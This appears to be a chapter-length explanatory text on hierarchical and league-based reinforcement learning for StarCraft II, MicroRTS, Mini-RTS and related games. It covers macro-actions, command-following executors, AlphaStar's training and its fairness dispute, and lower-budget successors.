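A *macro-action* is a single choice that triggers a fixed series of smaller orders. Macro-actions became the usual way to make the full game of StarCraft II learnable with modest computing power. The baseline agents of Vinyals and colleagues, which used screen and mouse actions, made no significant progress in the full game.

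*TStarBots* argues that many of those actions hardly matter. When a player builds a Roach Warren, which unlocks a type of soldier, the timing affects the whole match, but it makes little difference which worker builds it or exactly where it stands. TStarBot1, the learning agent, therefore chooses only when to build, and hand-written rules pick the worker and a random legal place. Its designers wrote 165 macro-actions:

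- 13 for buildings, 22 for production, 27 for upgrades and 3 for harvesting;
- 100 for combat, one for each ordered pair of ten map zones. For example, "Zone A attacks Zone B" sends the soldiers in A to attack any enemies in B, or to gather there if it is empty.

In the experiments, TStarBot1 used only three of the combat macro-actions, to speed up learning. It chose one macro-action every 32 frames, which reduced a match to between 300 and 1,200 decisions. Its only reward signal was whether it won or lost. Training took one to two days on one GPU and 3,840 CPU cores, and TStarBot1 needed about 7 million matches to reach a 75% win rate against the hardest built-in AI.

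The table gives win rates in percent against StarCraft II's built-in AI. At levels 8 to 10 the AI cheats, for example by seeing the whole map or gathering resources faster. TStarBot2, a second agent, has two levels of command but uses hand-written rules throughout.

| Agent | Level 1 | Level 4 | Level 7 | Level 9 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random macro-actions | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
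| TStarBot1, trained with PPO | 100 | 100 | 90 | 97 | 81 |
| TStarBot2, rules only | 100 | 100 | 99 | 98 | 90 |

The first row shows that the macro-actions don't win by themselves, so the agent had to learn when to use them. But TStarBot1 has only one learned level, so its results are evidence that longer actions help but don't show whether a learned hierarchy does.

The two agents also show that a high win rate against built-in opponents does not guarantee success against other opponents. TStarBot1 always beat TStarBot2, because it rushed and TStarBot2 had no rule for defending against rushes. Against human players of middling to good rank, TStarBot1 won 2 matches and lost 9, and it lost consistently once a player had noticed its preference for rushing. *TStarBots* attributes this to a lack of varied opponents and to weak exploration, since advanced units lie deep in the tech tree.

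Pang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft*, added a second learned level. They took their macro-actions from recordings of expert play, using an algorithm to find frequent sequences of commands. They then removed duplicates and camera movements and wrote code for the rest.

Every 8 seconds, a controller network chooses one of two sub-policies, one for the base and one for battle. The chosen sub-policy then picks a macro-action every second. A 15-minute match therefore contains about 112 controller decisions. The controller's reward is the sum of the rewards that the sub-policy earns during its turn:

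$$r^{c} = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_K$$

Every turn has the same length, so the controller doesn't have to compare long orders with short ones. But only one sub-policy acts at a time, so the army gets no new orders during the base sub-policy's 8-second turn.

The agent played on a small map with only two types of soldier. Its best version won 93% of 100 matches against level 7, the hardest built-in AI that doesn't cheat. In that version, the battle sub-policy could choose its own targets or send the army through a fixed list of likely enemy positions. An agent limited to this scripted attack won 78%, while one whose learned battle policy always chose the targets won 66%, partly because it often failed to find the last enemy buildings.

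Pang and colleagues also removed the controller and trained a single policy on the same macro-actions. At low difficulty, this policy did almost as well as the full hierarchy, so the macro-actions accounted for most of the success there. At level 7, the hierarchy was clearly better.

### Orders in plain language

A fixed list of macro-actions covers only what its designers thought of. In *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions*, Hu, Gong and colleagues (2019) let people write the orders instead. They extended Mini-RTS, whose command engine already turned orders such as "build a barracks" into moves. In 5,392 matches, one person wrote instructions and another carried them out. The matches produced 76,045 instructions, about 50,000 of them unique, and each instruction led to roughly seven low-level actions.

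Two networks then learned to imitate the two people. The *instructor* observes the game and decides whether to issue a new instruction and which one. The *executor* turns instructions into an order for every unit. It takes the last five instructions as input because a unit may still be following an older one, such as "keep scouting". For each unit, it learns how much weight to give each instruction.

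Hu and colleagues played these agents against an executor that had learned to copy human actions without any instructions. The results are percentages:

| How the executor reads an instruction | Win | Loss | Draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions (same model on both sides) | 41.2 | 40.7 | 18.1 |
| As one indivisible symbol | 49.6 | 37.9 | 12.5 |
| As an unordered set of words | 54.2 | 33.9 | 11.9 |
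| As words in order | 57.9 | 30.5 | 11.7 |

About half of the gain came from having instructions at all, and the rest from reading the words in them. An executor that reads words can make sense of a rare instruction because it has seen the same words in other instructions. The win rate with the best encoder also rose from 47.8% to 57.9% when the number of available instructions grew from 50 to 500. But the baseline never saw the written instructions, so the two-level agents also had more data to learn from. The experiment can't separate the benefit of the split from the benefit of the extra data.

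An agent that only imitates people also inherits their mistakes. In *Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Xu, Wang and Wu note that the human teams in this dataset won only about 47% of their matches against weak scripts. They wanted an executor that plays better than its human teachers but still obeys. If a commander orders a retreat with victory in sight, the units should retreat. Their objective is

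$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, c)\big] \le \delta$$

where $D$ is the human data, $c$ is the command and $\delta$ sets how far the agent may stray from what people did. Optimising both parts at once was unstable, so they alternate. In one phase, the agent plays without commands and learns to win. In the other, it imitates the human examples together with its own winning matches.

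The agent won more often than the baselines, and 30 volunteers who played alongside the different agents judged it the most obedient. However, the constraint measures obedience only indirectly, because it rewards resemblance to human play, whether or not the units carried out the command.

### Commands with a built-in test

Leenders and colleagues give every command a test that a program can apply to the game state. Their MicroRTS agent has a *strategist*, which fills four command slots, and an *executor*, which controls the units:

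| Slot | Possible commands | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | STABILIZE, GROW, HOLD, DOUBLE_BARRACKS | GROW: at least one more worker within 300 ticks |
| Army composition | LIGHT, HEAVY, RANGED or any pair of these | HEAVY: at least three new soldiers, 75% of them heavy |
| Posture | OFFENSE, DEFENSE, SPLIT, FLANK | OFFENSE: the army is in attacking positions at least half the time |
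| Workers | ECON_ONLY, HARASS | HARASS: a worker stays in the enemy's half for 40 checks in a row |

The slots have 4, 6, 4 and 2 commands, which makes $4 \times 6 \times 4 \times 2 = 192$ combinations. A single GridNet-type network executes all of them, and the commands change how it processes the map.

Training aims to maximize the executor's game reward under the constraint that each command $c$ succeeds at least 80% of the time.

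Each command has a *multiplier* $\lambda_c$, which sets how much obeying it counts in the PPO update. The advantage of an order is the game advantage plus, for each slot, the multiplier of the current command times the advantage for carrying it out:

$$A = \hat{A}_{\text{game}} + \sum_{j=1}^{4} \lambda_{c_j} \hat{A}_j$$

After each update, the program compares the command's recent success rate $\bar\rho_c$ with the target:

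$$\lambda_c \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[0.05,\,1]}\big(\lambda_c + 0.01\,(0.8 - \bar\rho_c)\big)$$

If HEAVY succeeds 60% of the time, its multiplier rises by 0.002 per update, or 0.2 over a hundred updates. If it succeeds 90% of the time, the multiplier falls by 0.001 per update. If a command's success rate stays below target without improving, even when its weight is near the maximum, the weight temporarily drops to the minimum so that the command doesn't keep the agent from learning to win.

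The strategist is a table rather than a network, and it records how often each combination of commands has won against each training opponent in each kind of situation. It also estimates which known opponent the current one resembles, based on the enemy's buildings, soldiers and workers so far. The training games had no fog of war, so it didn't need to send scouts to get this information.

During training, the strategist chooses by *Thompson sampling*, which draws a plausible win rate for each combination based on its results so far and favours the highest. Suppose one combination has won 6 of 8 games and another 1 of 2. Starting from a uniform prior, the first has an expected win rate of 0.7 and the second 0.5, but the second gets the higher draw about 24% of the time, so it still gets tried, though less often as evidence against it builds up. Leenders and colleagues add a rule that picks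 the least-used combination among those within 0.05 of the highest draw. Estimates for new combinations also use results from others that share their commands, since 192 combinations are too many to learn about separately.

### What the commands achieved

Leenders and colleagues compared this system with a flat PPO agent that had the same basic network, training opponents and number of steps. Each played 100 games against each of twelve opponents. The table shows win rates, leaving out draws, against the four strongest:

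| Opponent | Used in training | Flat PPO | Strategist and executor | Executor with fixed commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISocketAI, 2023 competition winner | No | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| TMA, 2024 competition winner | Yes | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| GridNet agent released with Gym-μRTS | Yes | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| ObiBotKenobi | No | 0.55 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The gains against RAISocketAI, ObiBotKenobi and the GridNet agent are statistically significant, but the differences against TMA and the eight weaker opponents are not. When the two agents played each other, the one with commands won 97 games out of 100.

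The last column shows that the strategist's decisions during play contributed little. In those games, the researchers chose one set of commands for each opponent in advance and kept it throughout. The results don't differ significantly from the strategist's against any opponent. Choosing the best set for each opponent, instead of one set for all, didn't improve results in games that weren't used to make the choice. A light army was best, or nearly so, against every opponent except a bot called CoacAI, where ranged soldiers did better.

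Leenders and colleagues conclude that the gain came from training the executor with commands. One likely reason is that the commands made it practise with every kind of army. The flat agent may have settled on the wrong soldiers against ObiBotKenobi. It built mostly ranged soldiers, and the executor trained with commands scored only 0.11 against the same opponent when the researchers fixed its command at RANGED, compared with 0.97 at LIGHT.

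Besides commands, the executor received extra rewards for progress on each command and direct supervision on which soldiers to produce. The flat agent had neither, so either could account for some of the gain. Training also took about 180 hours instead of 120, although other jobs were sharing the machine. Each result comes from one training run, and both agents trained on three maps but were compared on only one of them.

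### Commands that passed the test and changed nothing

By the end of training, all sixteen commands were within 0.05 of the 80% target or above it. Leenders and colleagues then tested whether the commands caused the behaviour in 134 games against three opponents. Midway through a game, they gave the trained executor either a reference set of commands or a set that differed in one slot, and compared what followed.

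| Command | Success rate in training | Measurement | Reference | With the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GROW | 0.82 | New workers | 0.91 | 2.23 |
| HEAVY | 0.75 | Heavy share of new soldiers | 0 | 1 |
| RANGED | 0.80 | Ranged share of new soldiers | 0 | 1 |
| OFFENSE | 0.79 | Army position, from own base (0) to enemy base (1) | 0.469 | 0.463 |
| HARASS | 0.79 | Share of workers in the enemy's half | 0.109 | 0.088 |

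The economy and army commands work, and they can determine who wins. Against CoacAI, the executor won all 8 games with light soldiers and lost all 8 when told to build heavy ones. The OFFENSE and HARASS commands passed their tests about 79% of the time but didn't measurably move the army or the workers forward.

A command can pass its test because the agent would have behaved that way anyway. The strategist could issue OFFENSE only when an army existed, and often that army was about to advance under any command. The success rate then reached its target, so the multiplier did not rise. Because a command without effect wins no more games than the default, the strategist also rarely chose OFFENSE, which left few chances to correct the problem. The posture slot stayed on DEFENSE throughout the 1,200 comparison games against the twelve opponents.

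The researchers propose measuring obedience during training as they did in this experiment, by comparing two commands issued in the same state. This would require extra simulated games but would measure what the command changes. The same doubt applies to any agent that scores well on matching its orders, including those that learn from human examples.

### Learning how to divide an army

The systems so far fix in advance which units belong together. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft Micromanagement with Influence Maps and Cluster-Based Scripts* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026), the upper level instead decides how many groups to form. The method covers only battles, not the economy.

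The program first summarises the battlefield as an *influence map*, a grid in which each of the agent's units adds 16 to its own cell and smaller amounts to the cells around it, down to 1 at the edge of a 7 by 7 square. Enemy units subtract the same amounts. The program turns the grid into a coloured image, counts how often each colour occurs and compresses the counts into a short code. The counts don't record where each colour appears, so the same formation in another corner of the map gets much the same code. Situations with similar codes are treated as one state, which keeps the number of states small enough for a table of values.

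From this state, the upper level chooses a clustering strength $C_s$ between 0 and 1. With $N$ units, the number of groups is

$$C_k = \lceil N(1 - C_s) + C_s \rceil$$

so eight soldiers form one group at $C_s = 1$, five at 0.5 and eight at 0. A standard clustering algorithm puts nearby soldiers together, and a lower-level table picks one of 11 scripts for each group, such as attacking the weakest nearby enemy, retreating or luring the enemy. Eight soldiers choosing separately would have $11^8$, or about 214 million, combinations. Two groups have 121.

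Each level has its own reward. The upper level's reward is the difference in total health between the two sides. Each group gets points for enemy health lost and enemies killed, and loses points for its own side's losses.

Bai and colleagues tested the method on StarCraft II battles between equal numbers of Marines, a basic soldier, and repeated each battle with the two sides' starting positions swapped. The table compares its average final score with that of MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams of agents:

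| Battle | Groups and scripts | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| 4 against 4, first layout | 49.0 | 22.3 |
| The same, sides swapped | 25.7 | 37.4 |
| 4 against 4, second layout | 78.1 | 64.5 |
| The same, sides swapped | 52.4 | 62.5 |
| 8 against 8 | 48.3 | 50.3 |
| The same, sides swapped | 47.2 | 74.4 |

MAPPO won every test battle. The new method won at least 98% in the first five settings and 92.5% in the last. Its large lead in two layouts disappears when the sides swap, and the average scores over all six are nearly equal, at 50.1 and 51.9. The new method is therefore competitive in small battles and produces tables that people can read, but it falls behind in the most complex battle. Bai and colleagues suspect that the compressed code becomes too coarse there.

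In another test, the whole team followed one script at a time instead of being split into groups. This matched the full method's score only in the second layout and its swapped version. Dividing the army therefore helped, at least compared with giving everyone the same order.

### Hierarchical against flat policies

The best-supported advantage of a hierarchy is that it shortens the chain of decisions. With a discount of 0.99, a win 300 macro-actions away keeps about 5% of its value, so TStarBot1 could learn from wins and losses alone. But its macro-actions also had the rules of the tech tree built in, which left it less to learn. No experiment covered here separates this effect from the effect of making fewer decisions.

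There is some direct evidence that parts of a split agent can be reused. Pang and colleagues replaced the scripted battle policy with a new network and kept the trained controller and base policy. The new agent learned faster than one that started from scratch. A flat network has no separate part to replace in this way. Steering also works, but only with commands that change behaviour, such as GROW and HEAVY but not OFFENSE.

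But fixed levels limit what an agent can learn. TStarBot1 places its buildings at random because its designers considered placement trivial, so it cannot learn where to put them. For TStarBot2, however, the same team tried several arrangements of six defensive buildings and chose a diamond, because the layout affected whether the base survived an early rush.

The flat agent in the MicroRTS comparison found a plan that no command describes. It beat TMA in all 100 games, and in 99 of them it used workers to destroy TMA's barracks by about tick 405, before it had built a real army. The closest command, HARASS, only requires a worker to stay in the enemy's half. The plan was narrow, though, and much the same approach lost 98 of 100 games to RAISocketAI.

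Levels that learn at the same time can also interfere with one another. To the controller, the sub-policies are part of the environment, and they change with every update. Pang and colleagues found that training all the networks together was sometimes unstable against strong opponents. Updating the controller and the sub-policies in turn made training more stable but required more matches. Leenders and colleagues have the same problem with their strategist's table, because old results describe an executor that has since changed. They gradually reduce the weight of those results.

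In all of these systems, people supplied the vocabulary of scripts, commands or sentences, because agents have trouble discovering useful levels on their own. Hu and colleagues warn that a hierarchy trained only on the final result can collapse into a single action, so that the upper level no longer decides anything. Pang and colleagues report that automatically learned options did worse than flat policies on some tasks, and that a well-known design with manager and worker networks was hard to tune. AlphaStar reached expert strength without hand-made levels, but it used far more computation than any of these systems.

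## What did it take to reach expert level in full StarCraft II?

AlphaStar plays the full game without scripts, macro-actions or written commands. When DeepMind and Blizzard released the StarCraft II Learning Environment in 2017, none of the baseline agents that played the full game this way won a match against the easiest built-in AI.

### The first attempts

The 2017 agents started from random settings, learned with an actor-critic method and gave orders through the screen-and-mouse interface. Some were rewarded only for the final result. The most successful of these learned to lift its Terran buildings off the ground and fly them out of reach, so the easy AI couldn't finish the match within the 30-minute limit. This earned the agent 0 for a draw instead of −1 for a loss, but it didn't lead to any wins.

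Other agents learned from the game's running score, which counts resources, units and buildings. Most of them kept the starting workers mining and built nothing. Their scores rose steadily, but they came no closer to winning.

### What AlphaStar observes and chooses

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe how AlphaStar works. At each step it receives a list of up to 512 units and buildings, with the type, owner, health and position of each. It also receives a 128 by 128 map with features such as terrain height, and a few totals such as its stock of resources. The list goes through a transformer, a network in which every item can influence how the others are processed. "Scatter connections" then place each unit's processed description at its position on the map.

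The game keeps a snapshot of any enemy building the player has seen, but mobile enemy units disappear from AlphaStar's list of units when they move back into the fog of war. AlphaStar has to keep track of them itself, using an LSTM, which carries memory from one step to the next.

The policy then chooses the parts of an action in this order, and each choice depends on the earlier ones:

1. the type of action, out of several hundred, such as moving, training a unit or shifting the camera;
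2. the delay before the next observation;
3. whether to carry out the order now or queue it behind earlier ones;
4. the units that will carry it out;
5. the target, either a unit or a point on a 256 by 256 grid.

A *pointer network* selects units by scoring the items on the list, so it works with a list of any length. AlphaStar has about $10^{26}$ possible choices per step, but each action gives the same order to every selected unit, so it needs several steps to give different units different orders.

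AlphaStar sets its own frame skip by choosing how long to wait before it next observes the game. It waits 370 milliseconds on average, but it can wait less in a battle or several seconds when little is happening. It therefore risks reacting late to a surprise.

### Starting from human games

Exploration was the main obstacle. As Vinyals and colleagues explain, an agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. It would have to give thousands of suitable orders in a row by chance before building aircraft improved its results.

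AlphaStar began by imitating people. Its designers trained one network per race (faction) on 971,000 recorded matches by players in the top 22%, then refined each network on 16,000 wins by much stronger players. Before any reinforcement learning, these networks ranked above 84% of human players.

Reinforcement learning could still have erased the variety in human play, and AlphaStar has two safeguards against this. The first is a penalty for drifting away from the imitation policy. Such a penalty commonly takes the form

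$$D = \sum_a \pi_{\text{human}}(a \mid s)\, \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{human}}(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

Suppose the imitation policy builds aircraft in 10% of cases. If the agent builds them in 5%, the penalty is only 0.02, but if it builds them in 0.1%, the penalty rises to 0.37. The agent can therefore shift its preferences with little penalty, but it is penalized heavily for abandoning an option.

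The second safeguard is a summary of one human player's strategy, which Vinyals and colleagues call $z$. It lists the first 20 units and buildings the player made, and the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared over the whole match. In many training matches, a main agent received a randomly drawn $z$ and earned extra rewards for following it. For the build order, the reward depended on the edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the agent's sequence into the human's. AlphaStar could choose its own strategy in matches against people.

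### Learning from the good part of a lost match

AlphaStar's main reward was the final result, without a discount. To reduce the noise in this signal, Vinyals and colleagues introduced an *upgoing* return:

$$G_t = \begin{cases} r_t + G_{t+1} & \text{if } Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) \ge V(s_{t+1}) \\ r_t + V(s_{t+1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $Q$ estimates the value of the action the agent took, and $V$ is the average value of the situation. The return uses what happened in the match for as long as the agent's actions are at least as good as usual. From the first worse-than-usual action, it uses the estimated value instead.

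Suppose an agent expands its economy in an even position and the value rises from 0 to 0.3. A few minutes later it walks its army into a trap and loses. Using the full return of −1 penalizes the expansion along with everything else the agent did, whereas the upgoing return gives the expansion an advantage of about 0.3 because the calculation stops just before the trap.

The training also had to use matches played by slightly older versions of the policy. A method called V-trace corrected the policy updates for this mismatch. The value network also received the opponent's observations as input, but only during training.

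### Going round in circles

Plain self-play can go in a circle, like the one formed by the three StarCraft bots of 2011. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the October announcement of the final agent, illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. An agent that prefers rock switches to paper, then scissors, then back to rock, beating its previous version each time.

*Fictitious self-play* breaks the cycle by training against all past versions equally. Once the history contains rock and paper, the best reply is paper again, which earns 0.5 on average, compared with 0 for scissors and −0.5 for rock. As the history grows, its mixture approaches one third each of rock, paper and scissors, which no opponent can exploit.

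In StarCraft, an agent also has to practise a strategy to play it well. DeepMind gives the example of three unit types that counter each other like rock, paper and scissors. If one type is easier to learn, the agent will concentrate on it and get worse at using the other two. Those two then look like poor strategies, even if they would be good with more training.

Training against every past version equally also wastes matches. Suppose an agent always beats 99 past players and always loses to one. It would spend only 1% of its matches on the opponent it needs to study. AlphaStar's league uses *prioritised* fictitious self-play, in which agent $A$ meets opponent $B$ with probability

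$$P(B) = \frac{f(P[A \text{ beats } B])}{\sum_C f(P[A \text{ beats } C])}, \qquad f(x) = (1-x)^p$$

where $p$ is a positive number that controls how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. Opponents that $A$ always beats get a weight of zero, so in the example all the matches go to the one it can't beat.

### Opponents whose job is to find weaknesses

Twelve agents trained in the league, all starting from the imitation policy. Frozen copies of them joined regularly as new opponents, and by the end there were almost 900.

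| Agent | Number | Opponents | Returns to the imitation policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | One per race | Current main agents (35%), all past players (50%), past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters (15%) | Never |
| Main exploiter | One per race | Main agents only | After each copy it adds |
| League exploiter | Two per race | All past players | After a quarter of its copies |

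A main exploiter trains to beat the current main agents. Its strategy may be a crude rush that would fail against other opponents, but the main agents still have to learn to stop it. If the exploiter wins less than 20% of its matches, it spends half its time playing older, easier versions of the main agents, because it would learn little from constant defeat. A league exploiter trains to find a strategy that no agent in the league can counter.

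The league's results support the comparison with rock-paper-scissors. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million sets of three players, including at least one exploiter, in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each at least 70% of the time. Only about 200 such sets consisted entirely of main agents. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, so the main agents were improving.

### What each part contributed

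Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts separately on one map, with both sides playing Protoss. These runs lasted at most $10^{10}$ steps, or about two and a half days at the speed of the main training run. They rated the resulting agents on an Elo scale. On this scale, a player that never acts has a rating of 0, the Very Easy built-in AI has 418, and the Elite AI, the strongest built-in AI that doesn't cheat, has 603.

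| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for drifting away | 1,400 |
| The same, with the strategy summaries $z$ as well | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent stayed below the Very Easy AI. When the agent started from imitation of human play, reinforcement learning added only 84 points. Most of the gain came from keeping the agent close to human strategies throughout training.

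The next table shows the effect of the exploiters. The last column measures how well the league's best mixture of players does against the best mixtures from other leagues, so a higher figure means the league is harder to exploit.

| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters too | 1,824 | 62% |

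An agent can have a high rating and still have forgotten how to beat an opponent it once knew how to beat. Agents trained with plain self-play reached a rating of 1,519, close to the 1,540 reached with a mixture of self-play and prioritised matches. But against the past version they did worst against, they won only 46% of games on average, compared with about 70% for the other methods. Agents trained with ordinary fictitious self-play could still beat their past versions, but their rating was only 1,143.

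Changes to the learning method made large differences too. Against a fixed set of opponents, an agent trained with V-trace alone won 49% of its matches. A better way of training the value function raised this to 73%, and adding upgoing returns raised it to 82%. The full method won only 22% when trained without the opponent's observations. The design of the network also mattered. After imitation alone, a basic network beat the Elite AI in 7% of matches, compared with 87% for the full design.

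These tests show what helped early in training, on one map and with one race. Nobody repeated the 44-day run without exploiters or human data, so it's uncertain how large the differences would have been by the end.

### Grandmaster level and its price

The final agents played on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, under anonymous accounts. They earned ratings of 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. All three ratings are in Grandmaster, the top of seven leagues, and higher than those of 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. Vinyals and colleagues estimated a rating of 6,334 for Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional player on the AlphaStar team. By Blizzard's formula, the Protoss agent would win about 46% of matches against a player with that rating.

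Each final agent played only 30 matches, so by a rough calculation its rating has a standard error of at least 130 points. A more serious limit, which Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge, is that the opponents didn't know whom they were facing. The rating therefore measures how AlphaStar did against people who had no chance to study it, and players who had studied it may have found it much easier to beat.

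According to Huang and colleagues, training used 3,072 cores on TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) and 50,400 CPU cores for 44 days. Each of the 12 agents used 128 TPU cores to learn, another 128 to choose moves in 16,000 simultaneous matches, and 4,200 CPU cores to run the game. A finished agent needs only one consumer graphics card to play.

### Did AlphaStar have an unfair advantage?

The dispute began with an earlier version. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's January announcement, reports 5–0 wins in December 2018 over TLO and another professional, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. Both series were Protoss against Protoss on one map, although TLO specialises in Zerg. This version had no camera and received details of every visible unit on the map at once, while a person sees one screen at a time.

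DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute (APM), compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. Critics objected that human APM includes many wasted clicks, such as repeated commands. Averages over a whole match also hide short bursts of speed, which can decide a battle. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind clarified that rapid-fire keys had inflated TLO's figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of either player.

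*TStarBot-X*, which describes a later agent from the Chinese company Tencent, gives an idea of how much the interface matters. Like AlphaStar, this agent could select units and give them an order in a single step, and 80% to 85% of its actions had an effect. An earlier version had to select units first and then give the order, as people do, and only about half of its actions had an effect after imitation training.

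DeepMind had argued in its January announcement that AlphaStar won through better decisions rather than faster clicks or reactions. AlphaStar took 350 milliseconds on average to react, and it moved its attention between parts of the map about 30 times a minute, much like the professionals. DeepMind also trained a version with a camera, which was almost as strong in matches within the league. But MaNa beat that version in an exhibition match, after it had trained for only seven days. One match proves little, but it was the only one against a professional that DeepMind reported for this version.

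DeepMind changed the conditions for the Battle.net matches later that year. AlphaStar had to use a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. The game may count each of these actions as three, because one action combines a selection, a command and a target. The limit therefore allows up to 66 counted actions in five seconds, or 792 APM. The game advances every 45 milliseconds, so AlphaStar could in principle take all 22 actions in a burst of about one second.

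In practice, AlphaStar was slower than its human opponents. "Peak" here is the level that a player stayed below 99.9% of the time:

| Race | AlphaStar, average APM | People, average APM | AlphaStar, peak APM | People, peak APM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200 | 260 | 554 | 789 |
| Protoss | 205 | 234 | 537 | 907 |
| Zerg | 259 | 317 | 823 | 1,663 |

These counts still include the wasted human clicks, so they don't settle the objection. Other differences remained. AlphaStar could select any set of its units anywhere on the map, and it received some facts that people have to remember or infer, such as how soon an enemy could fire again. Its aim was more accurate than a person's outside the camera view but less accurate inside it.

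TLO, who advised DeepMind on the limits and co-authored the AlphaStar paper, thought the conditions were very fair. He said AlphaStar's control was excellent but "doesn't feel superhuman", and that the agent could miss things when he attacked in several places at once. MaNa said he could still spot weaknesses.

Tests on the simplified setup suggest that speed was not the main source of AlphaStar's strength. Removing the action limit lowered its rating from 1,540 to about 1,400, possibly because the agent then focused on unit control at the expense of strategy. The camera was a handicap, since an imitation agent beat the Elite AI in 87% of matches with it and 96% without it. The October conditions limited AlphaStar's camera view and speed, but not its precision. Its Grandmaster rating therefore reflects both strategy and precise control, and the matches can't show how much each contributed.

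### Strong play for less

Tencent's team tried to copy AlphaStar's training with 288 graphics processors and 12,600 CPU cores. At first the league failed, with its players still using only a narrow range of strategies after five days. One training period for an exploiter, which took about a day on AlphaStar's hardware, would have taken more than ten days on Tencent's. With shorter periods, the exploiters were too weak to challenge the main agent.

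The team made up for part of the missing computation with human knowledge. It trained six extra imitation agents, each on matches that featured a particular unit or strategy, and used them as starting points for exploiters. Other exploiters continued training from earlier ones. The designers also wrote rules for a few critical situations, such as which building to prepare when the enemy is about to produce flying Mutalisks, and training pushed the agent towards the rule's choice. A player may face such a decision once in thousands of steps, so chance exploration rarely finds the right answer.

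They also cut the network from AlphaStar's 139 million parameters to 20 million. Giving rare actions more weight in imitation training raised the win rate against the Elite AI from 68% to 85%.

After 33 days, the agent had beaten a player from Diamond, the league below Master, 5–0 and two Master players 5–0 and 4–1. But it played only Zerg against Zerg on one map, without a camera, and neither Master player specialised in Zerg. The results of these fifteen matches are encouraging but fall far short of AlphaStar's, which covered three races and four maps.

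Agents in AlphaStar Unplugged, a benchmark that DeepMind released in 2023, learn only from recorded human matches, so training them doesn't require thousands of simultaneous games. The best agent won 90% of its matches against AlphaStar's imitation agent, which was much weaker than the Grandmaster version.

*Pluto*, a program for the original StarCraft, uses a single network to play the whole game with all three races. It learned through self-play and runs on an ordinary graphics card. Its release page doesn't report the training cost or a rating that would show how strong it is.

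In October 2026, a Reddit user called ToraxXx presented a Warcraft III agent trained on one desktop computer. Voss (2026) reports in *Warcraft III AI Beaten by Self-Play RL on One Desktop* that the agent won 90% of its matches against the "insane" built-in AI, which sees the whole map and collects double income. The agent received numbers such as unit positions and health instead of screen images, which saved a lot of computation. ToraxXx also credited work on making the game run faster.

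The training adjusted the built-in AI's income to keep the agent's win rate near 50%, so that matches were neither hopeless nor too easy. Voss calls the method self-play but doesn't explain how the agent's training was split between copies of itself and the built-in AI. The split matters because an agent can learn the habits of a scripted opponent it trains against, and this agent was also tested against the built-in AI.

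| Agent | Game | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | StarCraft II, all races | 3,072 TPU cores and 50,400 CPU cores, 44 days | Above 99.8% of ranked players |
| TStarBot-X | StarCraft II, Zerg only, one map | 288 GPUs and 12,600 CPU cores, 33 days | 9 wins in 10 matches against two Master players |
| Straka and colleagues' agent | Generals.io | 4 GPUs, 7 days | Beat the two strongest people |
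| ToraxXx's agent | Warcraft III | One desktop | 90% against the "insane" AI |

Agents that beat a built-in AI can still be much weaker than experts. DeepMind compared StarCraft II's Elite AI to a human player in Gold, the third-lowest of the seven leagues. AlphaStar's imitation agents beat the Elite AI in about 95% of matches, but their average rating was 3,699, more than 2,000 points below any of the final agents. TStarBot1 also beat the cheating built-in AI in most matches but lost most matches against people. The "insane" AI in Warcraft III may be harder to beat than the Elite AI, but its advantages are extra information and income, and it can't study an opponent and change its plan.

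A small budget can be enough to beat experts in a simpler game, such as Generals.io. Straka and colleagues' simulator can advance more than 40 million game turns per second on one graphics processor, and their agent needed no human examples. The agent also passed a longer test than AlphaStar did, winning 82.5% of 1,147 ranked matches over two months. In full StarCraft II, the closest anyone has come to AlphaStar's published result on a smaller budget has depended on human matches, hand-written rules and a narrower version of the game.

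## How does Mini-RTS shrink StarCraft to fit one machine?

Mini-RTS is a small strategy game that Facebook researchers wrote so that an agent could learn to play a whole match on one computer. They released it in July 2017 with ELF (Extensive, Lightweight and Flexible), a platform that runs many games at once and trains a network on them. In *Open source ELF*, Tian (2017) says that the goal was an affordable framework for research and that the game took two weeks to build.

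In *ELF*, Tian, Gong and colleagues (2017) trained an agent that won about two thirds of its full Mini-RTS matches against a scripted opponent. Training took one day on 6 CPUs and 1 GPU. In the same year, DeepMind's baseline agents failed at the full game of StarCraft II.

### The game

Each player starts with a base and mines minerals from deposits that hold 1,000 each. There are few things to build:

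| Unit or building | Role |
|---|---|
| Base | Trains workers and takes in minerals |
| Worker | Gathers minerals and builds barracks; slow and weak in a fight |
| Barracks | Trains both kinds of tank |
| Melee attacker | A tank with high health and damage but short range |
| Range attacker | A fast tank with long range but low health |

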